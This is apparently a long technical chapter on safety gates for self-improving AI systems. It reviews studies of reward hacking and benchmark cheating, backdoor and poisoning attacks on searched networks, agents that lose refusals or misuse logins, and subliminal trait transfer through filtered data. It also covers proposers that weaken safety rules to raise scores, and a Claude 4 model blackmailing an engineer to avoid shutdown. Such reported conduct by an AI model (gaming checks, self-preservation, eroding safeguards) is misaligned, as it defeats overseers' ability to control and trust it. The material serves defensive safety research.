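A hidden test exposes shortcuts that fail on new data. One exposed the memorised verses in the recitation study, and fresh science questions should expose a model that memorised the 448 old ones. A hidden test would not expose Kimi K2.5's substitution of an official model, because that model also performs well on new questions. Reading the code revealed the substitution, and comparing the submitted weights with those of published models would also catch it. Catching the AdderBoard trick also requires someone to inspect the program.

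Searching the code for a known kind of cheat is more reliable than asking a judge, but much narrower. Askarbekuly and colleagues counted the six-digit verse numbers in each program. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same result, but it would miss an agent that stored the answers in another form.

Planted shortcuts measure how readily an agent takes a shortcut, so a team can use them to choose a proposer before a search begins. They can't show whether a particular candidate in the real search is sound.

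After a correct alarm, a team must still repair the search by finding the step where the cheating began, discarding the results that depend on it and measuring the rest again. Li and colleagues introduced the HackBench benchmark in October 2026 to test whether agents can locate reward hacking in this way, and found that current research agents do not do it well enough. An AI judge can therefore stop a suspicious promotion, but people still need to trace the fault before the search resumes.

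## Testing for safety properties the score leaves out

A candidate can pass every check for luck, overfitting and cheating and still lose a safety property that the incumbent had. The repair company's instruction to run programs without asking the user caused such a loss, but a careful reader could spot it in the text of the change. When a search designs a neural network, the loss isn't visible in any text, so someone has to test for it.

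### Searched networks under attack

Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, compared networks from ten architecture-search methods with seven well-known hand-designed networks. They trained all 17 in the same way on three sets of small images. By the usual score, the searches had succeeded. On ImageNet32, the hardest of the three sets, the best searched network classified 76.8% of images correctly and the best hand-designed one 73.9%. Pang and colleagues then attacked the networks in five ways:

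| Attack | What the attacker does | How the searched networks fared |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an image slightly so that the network misreads it | More vulnerable on all three sets; on CIFAR-10, over 75% of attempts succeeded even at the hardest setting |
| Poisoning | Corrupts part of the training data | With 20% of labels wrong on CIFAR-100, they lost about 4 points more accuracy |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger that forces a chosen answer | Nearly 100% success against most of them on CIFAR-10 |
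| Copying | Builds a replica from the network's answers | Replicas were more faithful, though sometimes only slightly |
| Membership inference | Works out whether an image was in the training data | Easier on CIFAR-100, where attacks on hand-designed networks did little better than guessing |

Pang and colleagues attribute the weakness to scoring designs early in training, which favours those that learn quickly. A network learns quickly when its gradients, which show how a small change would affect its error, are smooth and vary little between images. An evasion attacker also uses gradients, but to change the image instead of the weights, so gradients that work well for training also work well for the attack. Before training, the gradients of the searched networks varied less than a hundredth as much as those of the hand-designed ones.

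An experiment with DARTS partly supports this explanation. Pang and colleagues made its network deeper and replaced the connections that let data skip a step, two changes that should slow early learning. The success rate of the harder evasion attack fell from 86.7% to 65.6%, and the backdoor attack's rate fell from 99.9% to 84.2%. But the changes also made the network more vulnerable to poisoning, so a gate that tested only for evasion would have measured the improvement without detecting the new weakness.

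### Why a weak attack is a poor safety test

The choice of attack also affects how searched networks compare with hand-designed ones. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) found that on smaller image sets, searched networks resisted simple one-step attacks better but did worse against stronger attacks that adjust the image repeatedly. On larger tasks, the hand-designed networks did better against all the attacks.

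Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 distinct designs in one popular search space, so their results don't depend on which networks they chose to compare. Among networks with the same number of parameters, average accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%. A search could therefore find a much more robust network without making it larger.

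Accuracy on ordinary images does not reliably identify those robust designs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, retrained the same designs on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training, and compared the rankings. The table gives the Spearman correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10:

| How the networks were trained | One-step attack | Repeated attack |
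|---|---|---|
| On ordinary images | 0.891 | 0.322 |
| On attacked images | 0.989 | 0.985 |

With ordinary training, adding only the one-step attack to a gate would provide little information beyond accuracy and would miss most of the differences under the stronger attack. Some of the disagreement in the top right cell may be noise, since networks without adversarial training probably score close to zero against an attack that strong.

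Adversarial training made a separate robustness score almost unnecessary in one search. The networks it found averaged 47.8% accuracy under the repeated attack when it selected only for ordinary accuracy, and 48.1% when it selected for robustness directly. The best design in the space reached 48.2%. Where such a training method exists, applying it to every candidate may work better than adding another test. However, it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. That best design classified only 79.4% of them correctly, compared with about 97% for the networks in the 2021 study, though those were trained for much longer.

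### How self-improving agents lost safety

A search over agents can change more than a network's design. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines four things that a self-improving agent may change: its model's weights, its memory of past tasks, its tools, and its workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers). The paper calls harmful changes that arise this way without an attacker "misevolution."

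In tests of self-training that changes a model's weights, all the systems tested became less safe on benchmarks of harmful requests or risky situations. These were models from Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains on its own solutions, a planning agent, and an agent that operates a computer. The computer agent avoided phishing links before its self-training and clicked on them afterwards. In a 200-step run of Absolute-Zero, safety declined gradually, although the training data the model made for itself contained nothing explicitly harmful.

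The largest measured drops came from memory and workflow. Both agents faced RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code:

| What changed | Model | Requests refused before | Requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, after three rounds of software repair | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow, after 20 rounds of tuning on coding problems | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% |

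The new workflow generated three solutions and had a model choose among them. This is a sensible way to write better code, but the selection step favoured detailed answers. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of requests, and the selection step prefers any program to a refusal, the whole system refuses only when all three attempts do. That happens 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how a workflow can remove most refusals without changing the model.

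The memory result is harder to interpret because the experiment had no control with neutral text of the same length. Before the change, the agent's standing instructions were a single sentence. Afterwards they included pages of strategies, with advice to learn from earlier successes. Any long text about completing coding tasks might have lowered the refusal rate. But when Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references only, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, so how the agent used its memory does seem to matter.

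In the tool tests, eight models handled 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to build a tool, and the second put that tool in a situation where careless use was dangerous. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. That rate is worrying for anyone who lets agents write their own tools, but without an earlier rate for comparison, it does not show that the agents had become less safe.

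### SEABench and the question of cause

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABench* that the earlier work compared overall failure rates without showing that self-improvement caused particular failures. Agents behave differently from run to run, so an evolved agent may fail a test that the original would also have failed in another run.

SEABench compares each evolving agent with a copy that cannot change itself. Both work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and similar data. In each of 48 sequences, the evolving agent first does ordinary tasks and may revise its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. Das and colleagues then prevent further changes and give both agents safety tests that they can complete without doing harm. In one typical failure, an agent had built a tool that removed private details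 only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

With three recent models, the evolving agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks and their twins completed 35.7%. A gate that measured only task completion would usually have promoted the evolved version, but the evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their twins failed none.

That zero is a product of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept tests that the unchanged agent passed, then rewrote them repeatedly in search of versions that only the evolving agent would fail. They acknowledge that the resulting cases are not representative. A fairer comparison uses every version of the tests that the search tried, including the unsuccessful ones:

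| | Evolving agent | Unchanged twin |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3,435 | 3,435 |
| Safety failures | 1,105 (32.2%) | 833 (24.3%) |
| Tests that only this agent failed | 514 | 242 |

On this evidence, self-improvement raised the failure rate by about eight percentage points, from a level that was already high. This is probably an overestimate, because the search was for tests that the evolving agent would fail. A single pair of runs is weak evidence, because in about a third of the cases where only one agent failed, it was the unchanged one (last row). A single model, Kimi K2.5, also judged all the behaviour, including its own.

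The failure rate depended on what the agent had changed. In the selected tests, agents that revised their tools failed 56% of the time, compared with 39% for those that revised their instructions and 37% for those that revised their memory. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before it acts. The monitor caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the fault lay in the instructions or memory, but only 55% when it lay in a tool, because the reasoning can look harmless even when the tool's code is harmful. A gate should therefore inspect and test saved tools directly.

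### Subliminal learning

Many successors are models trained partly on text that an earlier model wrote. The obvious precaution is to remove anything objectionable from that text, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and co-authors described a way for traits to survive such filtering, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

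1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats.
2. It continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student model trains on the remaining lists, without seeing the instruction.
5. Asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

A short calculation shows why this can happen when both models start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount d. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The part of this movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to

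dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. Training on the teacher's outputs therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. Even with shared weights, the calculation does not say how much of any particular trait will carry over.

The conditions for subliminal learning are still in dispute. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model trained with its usual opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it.

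Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. Both results could be right, since the studies used different models and learning rates. Tang and colleagues also showed that shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. They compared each student with control students that had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference:

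| Teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first row matters most for a promotion gate because a successor often starts from the same base model as the version that produced its training data.

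### What filtering can and cannot remove

A filter that reads one example at a time can miss a signal that lies in the dataset as a whole. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared. These lists produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia model family and 5 to 36% in the OLMo family.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that people cannot see such patterns by reading the data, and that even someone who traced a behaviour to the right examples would not understand the connection. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested automatic methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a behaviour, and concluded that they do not reliably filter out subliminal learning. For some animals, even tokens with negative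 scores strengthened the model's preference for the animal, when they should have weakened it.

Filtering the text is also not enough when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, because the designer has to filter those as well. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probability for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues screened the text for references to the target animal, but the preference for that animal still passed from teacher to student, including in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, ignoring its probabilities for animal names greatly reduced the transfer.

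The experiments mostly concern small models and harmless preferences, so they do not show how easily a dangerous trait would spread through a real training process. But they do show that a model can't be assumed free of a trait just because its training data looks free of it. It is safer to test the trained successor, and to compare it with a control trained on data from a different teacher if the budget allows. Testing only the teacher isn't enough, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees. Even testing the successor for one trait, such as a love of cats, will not reveal other traits that nobody thought to test for.

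### Adding a safety benchmark to the gate

The natural response to all these losses is to add a safety benchmark and reject candidates that fail it. Anthropic's experience shows how this can go wrong. Its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas:

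| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

A gate that used this test would rate the last two models as equally safe. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, with situations unlike the training examples. In that audit, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour, whereas the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. Two released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved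 far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

The narrow training left most of the problem in place and removed the test signal that had revealed it. Models can learn many different lessons and still behave well on the same set of examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values, followed by identical alignment training, and the models could end up with different values.

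Kutasov and colleagues trained on the test-like cases. A gate only selects among proposals, which is a weaker pressure, but over many rounds it can have the same effect. Suppose that of every ten proposals that improve the safety score, nine fix only the situations in the benchmark and one makes the agent safer in general. Since both kinds raise the score, nine out of ten promotions will be narrow fixes. A proposer that reads the logs of failed safety tests will probably produce an even higher share of narrow fixes, because a rule against one specific failure is easy to write.

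### Separate tests for selection and audit

A gate needs two sets of safety tests. The selection set helps decide which candidates advance. The audit set is held out from the search and shows whether improvement on the selection set extends beyond it.

The audit has to test different kinds of situations from those in the selection set. A random half of the same benchmark would expose an agent that had memorised particular dilemmas, but not one that had learned to behave well only in dilemmas of that type. For example, nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and the failures appeared when the model acted on its own with tools. An audit made up of more conversations could have missed them. For the repair company, the selection set might check whether the agent asks before running a program, while the audit checks whether it asks before deleting files,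 sending messages or using a customer's password.

The search must also not use the audit's results as feedback, because even rejections without details would gradually turn the audit into a second selection set. Running the audit only on finalists slows this process. After a failure, people should look for the cause before the search resumes, move the failed cases into the selection set, and write new cases for the audit.

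Safety tests also need a different burden of proof from performance tests. If a safety check rejects a candidate only on clear evidence of harm, the candidate passes whenever the result is uncertain, and results from small tests are nearly always uncertain. Suppose the incumbent behaves dangerously in 1% of situations and the candidate in 2%. To detect this doubling four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the company would need to test each version in about 1,800 independent situations. With 200 each, it would expect two failures from the incumbent and four from the candidate, which is too small a difference to show that the candidate is more dangerous.

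The company should instead set a maximum acceptable failure rate and require evidence that the candidate is below it. If a candidate handles n independent situations without failing, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Having no failures in 300 situations supports a limit of 1%, and a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000. These figures apply only to situations like those in the audit, and only if the candidate behaves in the audit as it would in real use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

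## Keeping safeguards intact over many promotions

A gate evaluates one candidate at a time, so it can miss damage that builds up over many promotions. Each candidate can pass with a small loss, and those losses can add up to a large one. A safeguard can also disappear without changing any score.

### Small losses that add up

Hamm and Zhang describe a promotion gate by four settings, whose initials give their model its name, TAME:

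- The tolerance is how far a candidate may fall below a reference level in any one category of tasks.
- The anchor is that reference level. It can be the incumbent's score, the score at the start of the run or the best score so far.
- The margin is the gain in average score over the incumbent that a candidate needs.
- The evaluation data are the tasks that decide, either one reused set or fresh tasks hidden from the proposer.

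Suppose the repair company gives equal weight to two categories: repairing programs, and asking the user before a risky step. It sets a tolerance of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, and uses the incumbent as the anchor. Each new candidate scores 0.05 lower on asking and 0.07 higher on repairs. The average rises by 0.01 and neither category falls too far, so the gate promotes it every time:

| Promotions | Asking | Repairs | Average |
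|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

After 14 promotions, the average has risen by 0.14 and the asking score has fallen by 0.70. The chain ends only because the repair score has almost reached its maximum. If the anchor is the score at the start of the run, the gate promotes the first candidate and rejects the second, which would lower the asking score to 0.90. This limits the loss to 0.05 but also keeps the average at 0.51.

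A larger margin limits the total loss only by limiting the number of promotions. To be sure of keeping that loss to 0.10 in this example, the company would need a margin of about 0.15, which few single changes could meet. Many existing checks still use the incumbent as the baseline, including SAGE's cap on broken tasks and the Infinity Machine's gate. The Infinity Machine's gate allows a drop of 0.03 per promotion, so it could allow a drop of 0.30 over ten.

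The start anchor protects only the starting level, so a category can improve and then lose the whole gain. The record anchor, the best score so far, prevents this. In another example from Hamm and Zhang, the tolerance is 0.02. One category first climbs from 0.50 to 0.80, and each later candidate then takes 0.019 off it while raising the average:

| Anchor | Category at the end | Average at the end |
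|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| Start | 0.496 | 0.578 |
| Record | 0.781 | 0.458 |

A gate that doesn't use an average score can return to a version it already replaced. Suppose a gate promotes whichever version wins more categories. Version A scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three categories, B scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, and C scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. B beats A in two categories, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two, so the gate can replace A with B, B with C, and C with A. The same can happen when a language model judges versions in pairs.

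### Anchors in noisy tests

With real tests, a fixed anchor limits the loss to the tolerance plus twice the largest error in the scores. For six categories and 300 decisions, Hamm and Zhang prove a limit of 0.54 with 100 tasks per category and 0.08 with 20,000. A limit of 0.54 is too weak to be useful, and few agent developers could run enough tasks to reach 0.08.

Anchors did much better than the proven limit in simulations with 100 tasks per category. Hamm and Zhang simulated three kinds of system in which gains in one category often caused losses in another. With the incumbent as anchor, at least one category had fallen more than 0.2 below its starting score in 5–15% of runs after 100 decisions, and in 20–58% after 300. With a start or record anchor, the share of runs with such a loss never rose above 1%. But these anchors blocked most of the available improvement in two of the three systems.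 A start anchor also failed when the proposer could see the test tasks and write fixes for them, because the anchor then protected only the inflated score.

Hamm and Zhang then had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, edit one prompt that covered six kinds of mathematics problem. Each run started from a crude prompt and had 50 promotion decisions. They counted a category as lost if its accuracy fell more than 20 points below its start in any prompt the gate promoted:

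| Gate | Runs that lost a category | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 7 of 15 | 44 points |
| Margin, no anchor | 6 of 15 | 40 points |
| Margin, incumbent anchor | 0 of 15 | 34 points |
| Margin, start anchor | 0 of 15 | 37 points |
| Margin, record anchor | 0 of 15 | 34 points |

Without an anchor, 13 of 30 runs lost a category, compared with none of 30 with a start or record anchor. In one of the 13, accuracy on geometry fell from 29% to 8% while the average rose from 39% to 61%. The lost category had recovered by the final prompt in all 13 runs, so a test at the end would have missed the loss. If every promotion had been deployed, users would have had the bad versions for 1 to 21 of the 50 decisions.

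The incumbent anchor did as well as the fixed ones here, but its runs had only about four promotions each, too few for small losses to add up. The experiment therefore supports checking every category, but the support for a fixed anchor comes from the worked chain and the simulations.

### Safeguards that hide each other

An anchor can protect only what the tasks measure. Suppose one safety rule requires the repair agent to ask before running a program, and another requires it to run the program only in a disposable copy of the customer's files. Either rule alone prevents damage. If the proposer deletes the first rule, the agent still causes no damage in any test, so a gate that counts damage would not reject the change. Deleting the second rule as well would then expose the customer's files.

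*Masked Erosion* calls the first kind of deletion masked. It measures the loss by the drop in the system's margin, the smallest number of further deletions that would make harm appear. The repair agent's margin falls from two to one when the agent loses the first rule. This safety margin differs from TAME's margin, which is a minimum gain.

The study uses two simulated environments, each with one kind of harm and four written safeguards:

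| | AppWorld | OpsSim |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Use a person's apps, with the help of saved notes | Clear out-of-date entries from a computer service |
| Trap | A note holds another user's working login | A note suggests a command that also deletes an entry in use |
| Safeguard 1 | Label each note with its owner | Stay within the request |
| Safeguard 2 | Use a login only if it matches the user's own | Ask the owner before deleting |
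| Safeguard 3 | Check the account after logging in | Use administrator rights only when necessary |
| Safeguard 4 | General rule against using others' logins | Rehearse broad deletions first |

The researchers ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules, mostly with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent. A typical loop had eight rounds and tested each candidate on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap. In 393 of the loops the deletions were artificial, because each round's proposal was to remove a randomly chosen safeguard from those remaining. These loops show how a gate responds to deletions, but not how often a real proposer would suggest them.

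The researchers measured the harm rate for all 16 combinations of safeguards in each environment, and counted a system as protected if it caused harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. In AppWorld, either of the first two safeguards alone protected DeepSeek, and the full set had a safety margin of two. A masked deletion there caused new harm in only 1.6% of trap tasks, so a test with four trap tasks would reveal the new harm about 6% of the time (1 − 0.984⁴ ≈ 0.062).

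### Deletions that pass by chance

A masked deletion can pass because of drift or selection, terms the researchers borrow from genetics. In drift, the deletion barely affects task success, and the candidate wins by luck.

The AppWorld deletions were of this kind. A greedy gate accepted 48% of them. Five of its six loops lost protection, and four of those five had no safeguards left. A paired test at the 5% level accepted 4% of the deletions, and all six of its loops stayed protected.

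The paired test slows drift but doesn't end it, because every round could produce another false promotion. The researchers' model predicts that 19% of such loops would be unprotected after 64 rounds and 77% after 200. Spreading one error budget over the whole run would nearly eliminate this risk, but by round 64 the gate would accept a real improvement of 27.5 points only 4% of the time.

### Deletions that improve the score

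In selection, removing the safeguard does raise task success. In OpsSim, the agent had only three steps per task, and the safeguards used up steps. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Asking the owner was the only safeguard that gave protection on its own, but it also lowered task success. The agent lost protection in 7 of 12 loops under the paired gate, compared with 11 of 12 under the greedy gate.

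To control this cost, the researchers gave the agent a fourth step and had the owner leave some questions unanswered. The table shows how many paired-test loops lost protection:

| Success lost by asking the owner | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | – | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8 points | – | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15 points | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – |
| 32 points | – | 4 of 6 | – |

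When the safeguard lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 15 points, all six harnesses kept it with 20-task batches and lost it with 40-task batches. With no losses, a change needs at least five wins to pass the paired test. A batch of 40 has about 36 ordinary tasks, so removing the safeguard gains 5.4 wins on average and passes about 75% of the time. In a batch of 20, it gains 2.7 wins on average and passes about 8% of the time.

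The test works correctly in both cases, because the gain that the larger batch detects is real. A company that enlarges its test set to prevent lucky promotions will therefore also promote candidates that score slightly higher because they removed a safeguard, unless the gate checks that the safeguards are still there. The 120-task results are less certain than the others, because those batches repeated tasks from a smaller pool. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances.

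The researchers had predicted these breaking points before running the loops, at costs of about 20, 9 and 3 points for the three batch sizes. Of all 177 predictions they registered during the study, 113 held, 49 failed, and the rest held partly or could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 predictions behind the main claims held in full. One failed prediction was that losses would keep rising with cost, but the table shows they fell from six loops to four at the highest cost. The researchers judge that no failure reversed a main claim.

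Developers have reasons to trim instructions. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Claude Code's system prompt recently shrank by 80%, and that lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the latest models' work. He does not say that the removed text included any safety rules.

In the 18 loops where a language model could rewrite the harness freely, it rarely deleted a whole safeguard and more often weakened the check inside one. One proposed rewrite told the agent to verify the account after logging in only if it was already unsure whose login it had used. With this as the only safeguard, DeepSeek misused logins in 63% of trap runs, compared with 38% under the original wording. The gates accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on fresh tasks by 7.5 points on average, so selection seems to work on wording as well as on whole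 rules.

### When another model uses the same harness

The safety margin depends on the model as well as the text. The researchers tested single AppWorld safeguards with DeepSeek and with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, on the same trap tasks:

| Safeguards in place | Misuse with DeepSeek | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| Owner labels only | 0% | 13% |
| Matching logins only | 2% | 60% |
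| Account check only | 45% | 40% |
| General rule only | 23% | 47% |
| None | 73% | 60% |

For DeepSeek, owner labels and matching logins are interchangeable. Qwen3-30B depends on the labels and gets no measurable protection from the matching rule alone.

In one loop, the gate rejected any candidate that caused new harm on the batch's trap tasks, but it still accepted three deletions in a row, leaving only the matching rule. On separate test tasks, the final harness misused logins in 2.5% of trap runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B. A company could switch models without editing the harness, for instance by sending some requests to a cheaper model.

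The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few companies would use it for this job. Two stronger models misused logins in at most 5% of runs with the same harness. Deleting the written rules against some other harms also made little difference with strong models, which avoided those harms anyway. The danger is greatest when a new model needs a safeguard that its predecessor didn't.

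### Freezing safeguards or removing them one at a time

The simplest remedy is to stop the proposer from editing safety text. In four AppWorld loops with free rewriting, the researchers restored the original safety text before every evaluation. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40% at the start and 60% under a greedy gate that allowed safety edits. Their misuse rate was zero with DeepSeek and about 2% with Qwen3-30B. In the three-step OpsSim tests, freezing only the rule to ask the owner kept all six loops protected and lowered the success rate by about 5 points.

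Text outside the frozen part can still undermine it. One of the four harnesses gained a tip that discouraged extra account checks. GEPA's three final harnesses all kept the login rules word for word, but in two of them the template for saved notes had become an instruction to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules. Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one of these two harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. An AI judge marked all the safeguards in both as intact.

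The second remedy is an ablation audit, which removes one safeguard at a time from the candidate and tests what is left. The gate promotes the candidate only if every reduced version is still protected. The repair agent with both rules passes, because either rule alone is enough. A candidate with only one rule fails even though it is still safe, because removing that rule leaves it unprotected.

The researchers compared this audit with other gates in six AppWorld loops each, all starting with a safety margin of two:

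| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Average safety margin left | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, no new harm on the batch's traps | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, plus 120 trap runs per candidate | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, plus an ablation audit | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

With the 120 trap runs, all six loops stayed protected under DeepSeek, but five ended one deletion away from harm. The ablation audit took a similar amount of computation and left harnesses that were much safer with the weaker model. The paired test did best only because these deletions brought almost no gain, and it failed in OpsSim, where the deletions did bring gains.

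Ablation audits also have drawbacks. In the three-step OpsSim tests, the audit kept every loop protected by retaining three safeguards, but this lowered task success by 35 points. Thirty runs per reduced version is also a small sample, since a version with a true harm rate of 10% passes about 18% of the time. And because the audit checks whether each safeguard is needed, not how well it is worded, it let the matching rule become weaker in all three loops with free rewriting.

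Freezing suits rules the designer already knows are essential, and an ablation audit can show whether the rest of the harness provides any backup. Both need repeating when the underlying model changes, ideally with the weakest model that might use the harness. When the researchers ran the ablations with Qwen3-30B, the gate accepted no deletions.

### Changes that are safe only apart

Promotions can also create a danger by adding things. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose prompt lists the people allowed to see bank details. One update adds Bob to the list, and another saves a new bank account in the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

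To see how often this happens, they paired updates to different parts of a harness, such as its memory and its tools, and kept only the pairs in which each update was safe and useful alone. The combination was unsafe in 22 of 157 pairs on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third. These rates differ too much to suggest a general figure. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together, although every smaller combination was safe.

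A gate that tests each candidate on top of all earlier promotions tests the combination only if some task uses both parts at once. The researchers therefore added a monitor that checks combinations as they come into use, before the agent acts. It reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% and checked only 20–34% of the actions.

Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026, when it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, according to InfoQ (2026), but wider ablation tests later found a 3% drop on two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days and says it reduced quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

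### When an old test result goes out of date

A version that was safe when it was promoted can also become unsafe when conditions change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must check a user's permission before each protected action. An optimised version saves the answer and checks again only when the user's access token changes. It passes every test and is more efficient. The service then introduces delegated permission, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token. When that happens, the optimised agent relies on its saved answer and keeps acting without permission.

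The researchers ran 48 searches with archive components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code. When the archive kept its old scores after the rules changed, 22 searches kept selecting an unsafe program, even though each of those archives contained a correct one. Rescoring the archive under the new rules reduced this number to zero on the main tests. On differently composed tests, 3 of the 48 programs were still unsafe.

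Rejecting candidates does not make a faulty incumbent safe. In 14 cases, the incumbent and both new proposals failed the current tests, and the usual rule of keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running. Returning to the original program, which was still correct, restored safety in all 14. When nothing passes, a gate therefore needs to fall back to an older version that passes the current tests or, if there is none, pause.

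Safety also depends on which version the proposer edits next. In tests starting from the same 42 failures, six rounds of editing the failed programs left 14 unsafe, while six rounds of editing the originals left one unsafe. Stronger editing models repaired most failures from either starting point, but users still needed protection until the repairs were made. In a larger set of runs, those whose gates either tested every candidate fully or returned to a version that passed the current tests ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing.

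## What an automatic gate can guarantee

All the gates described so far make mistakes, and reducing one kind of error often increases the other. Theorems published in 2026 show that some of this trade-off is unavoidable, but they rest on strong assumptions that many real gates don't meet.

### A candidate that defeats any gate

Moser and colleagues treat every version of a system as a computer program. A perfect gate would always reach a decision and make neither false promotions nor false rejections. To show that no such gate exists, they use a very simple definition of quality. A program's true score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The proof has five steps:

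1. Suppose a perfect gate exists, and take as the incumbent a program that outputs 0. Its true score is 0.
2. Write a candidate that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate's own code.
3. If the gate's verdict is "promote", the candidate outputs 0. If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.
4. If the gate promotes this candidate, the candidate's true score is 0, so the promotion is false.
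5. If the gate rejects it, its true score is 1, so the gate has turned down a real improvement.

The candidate is good if rejected and bad if accepted, so the gate is wrong either way. Step 2 needs a program that can use its own complete code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that such a program exists.

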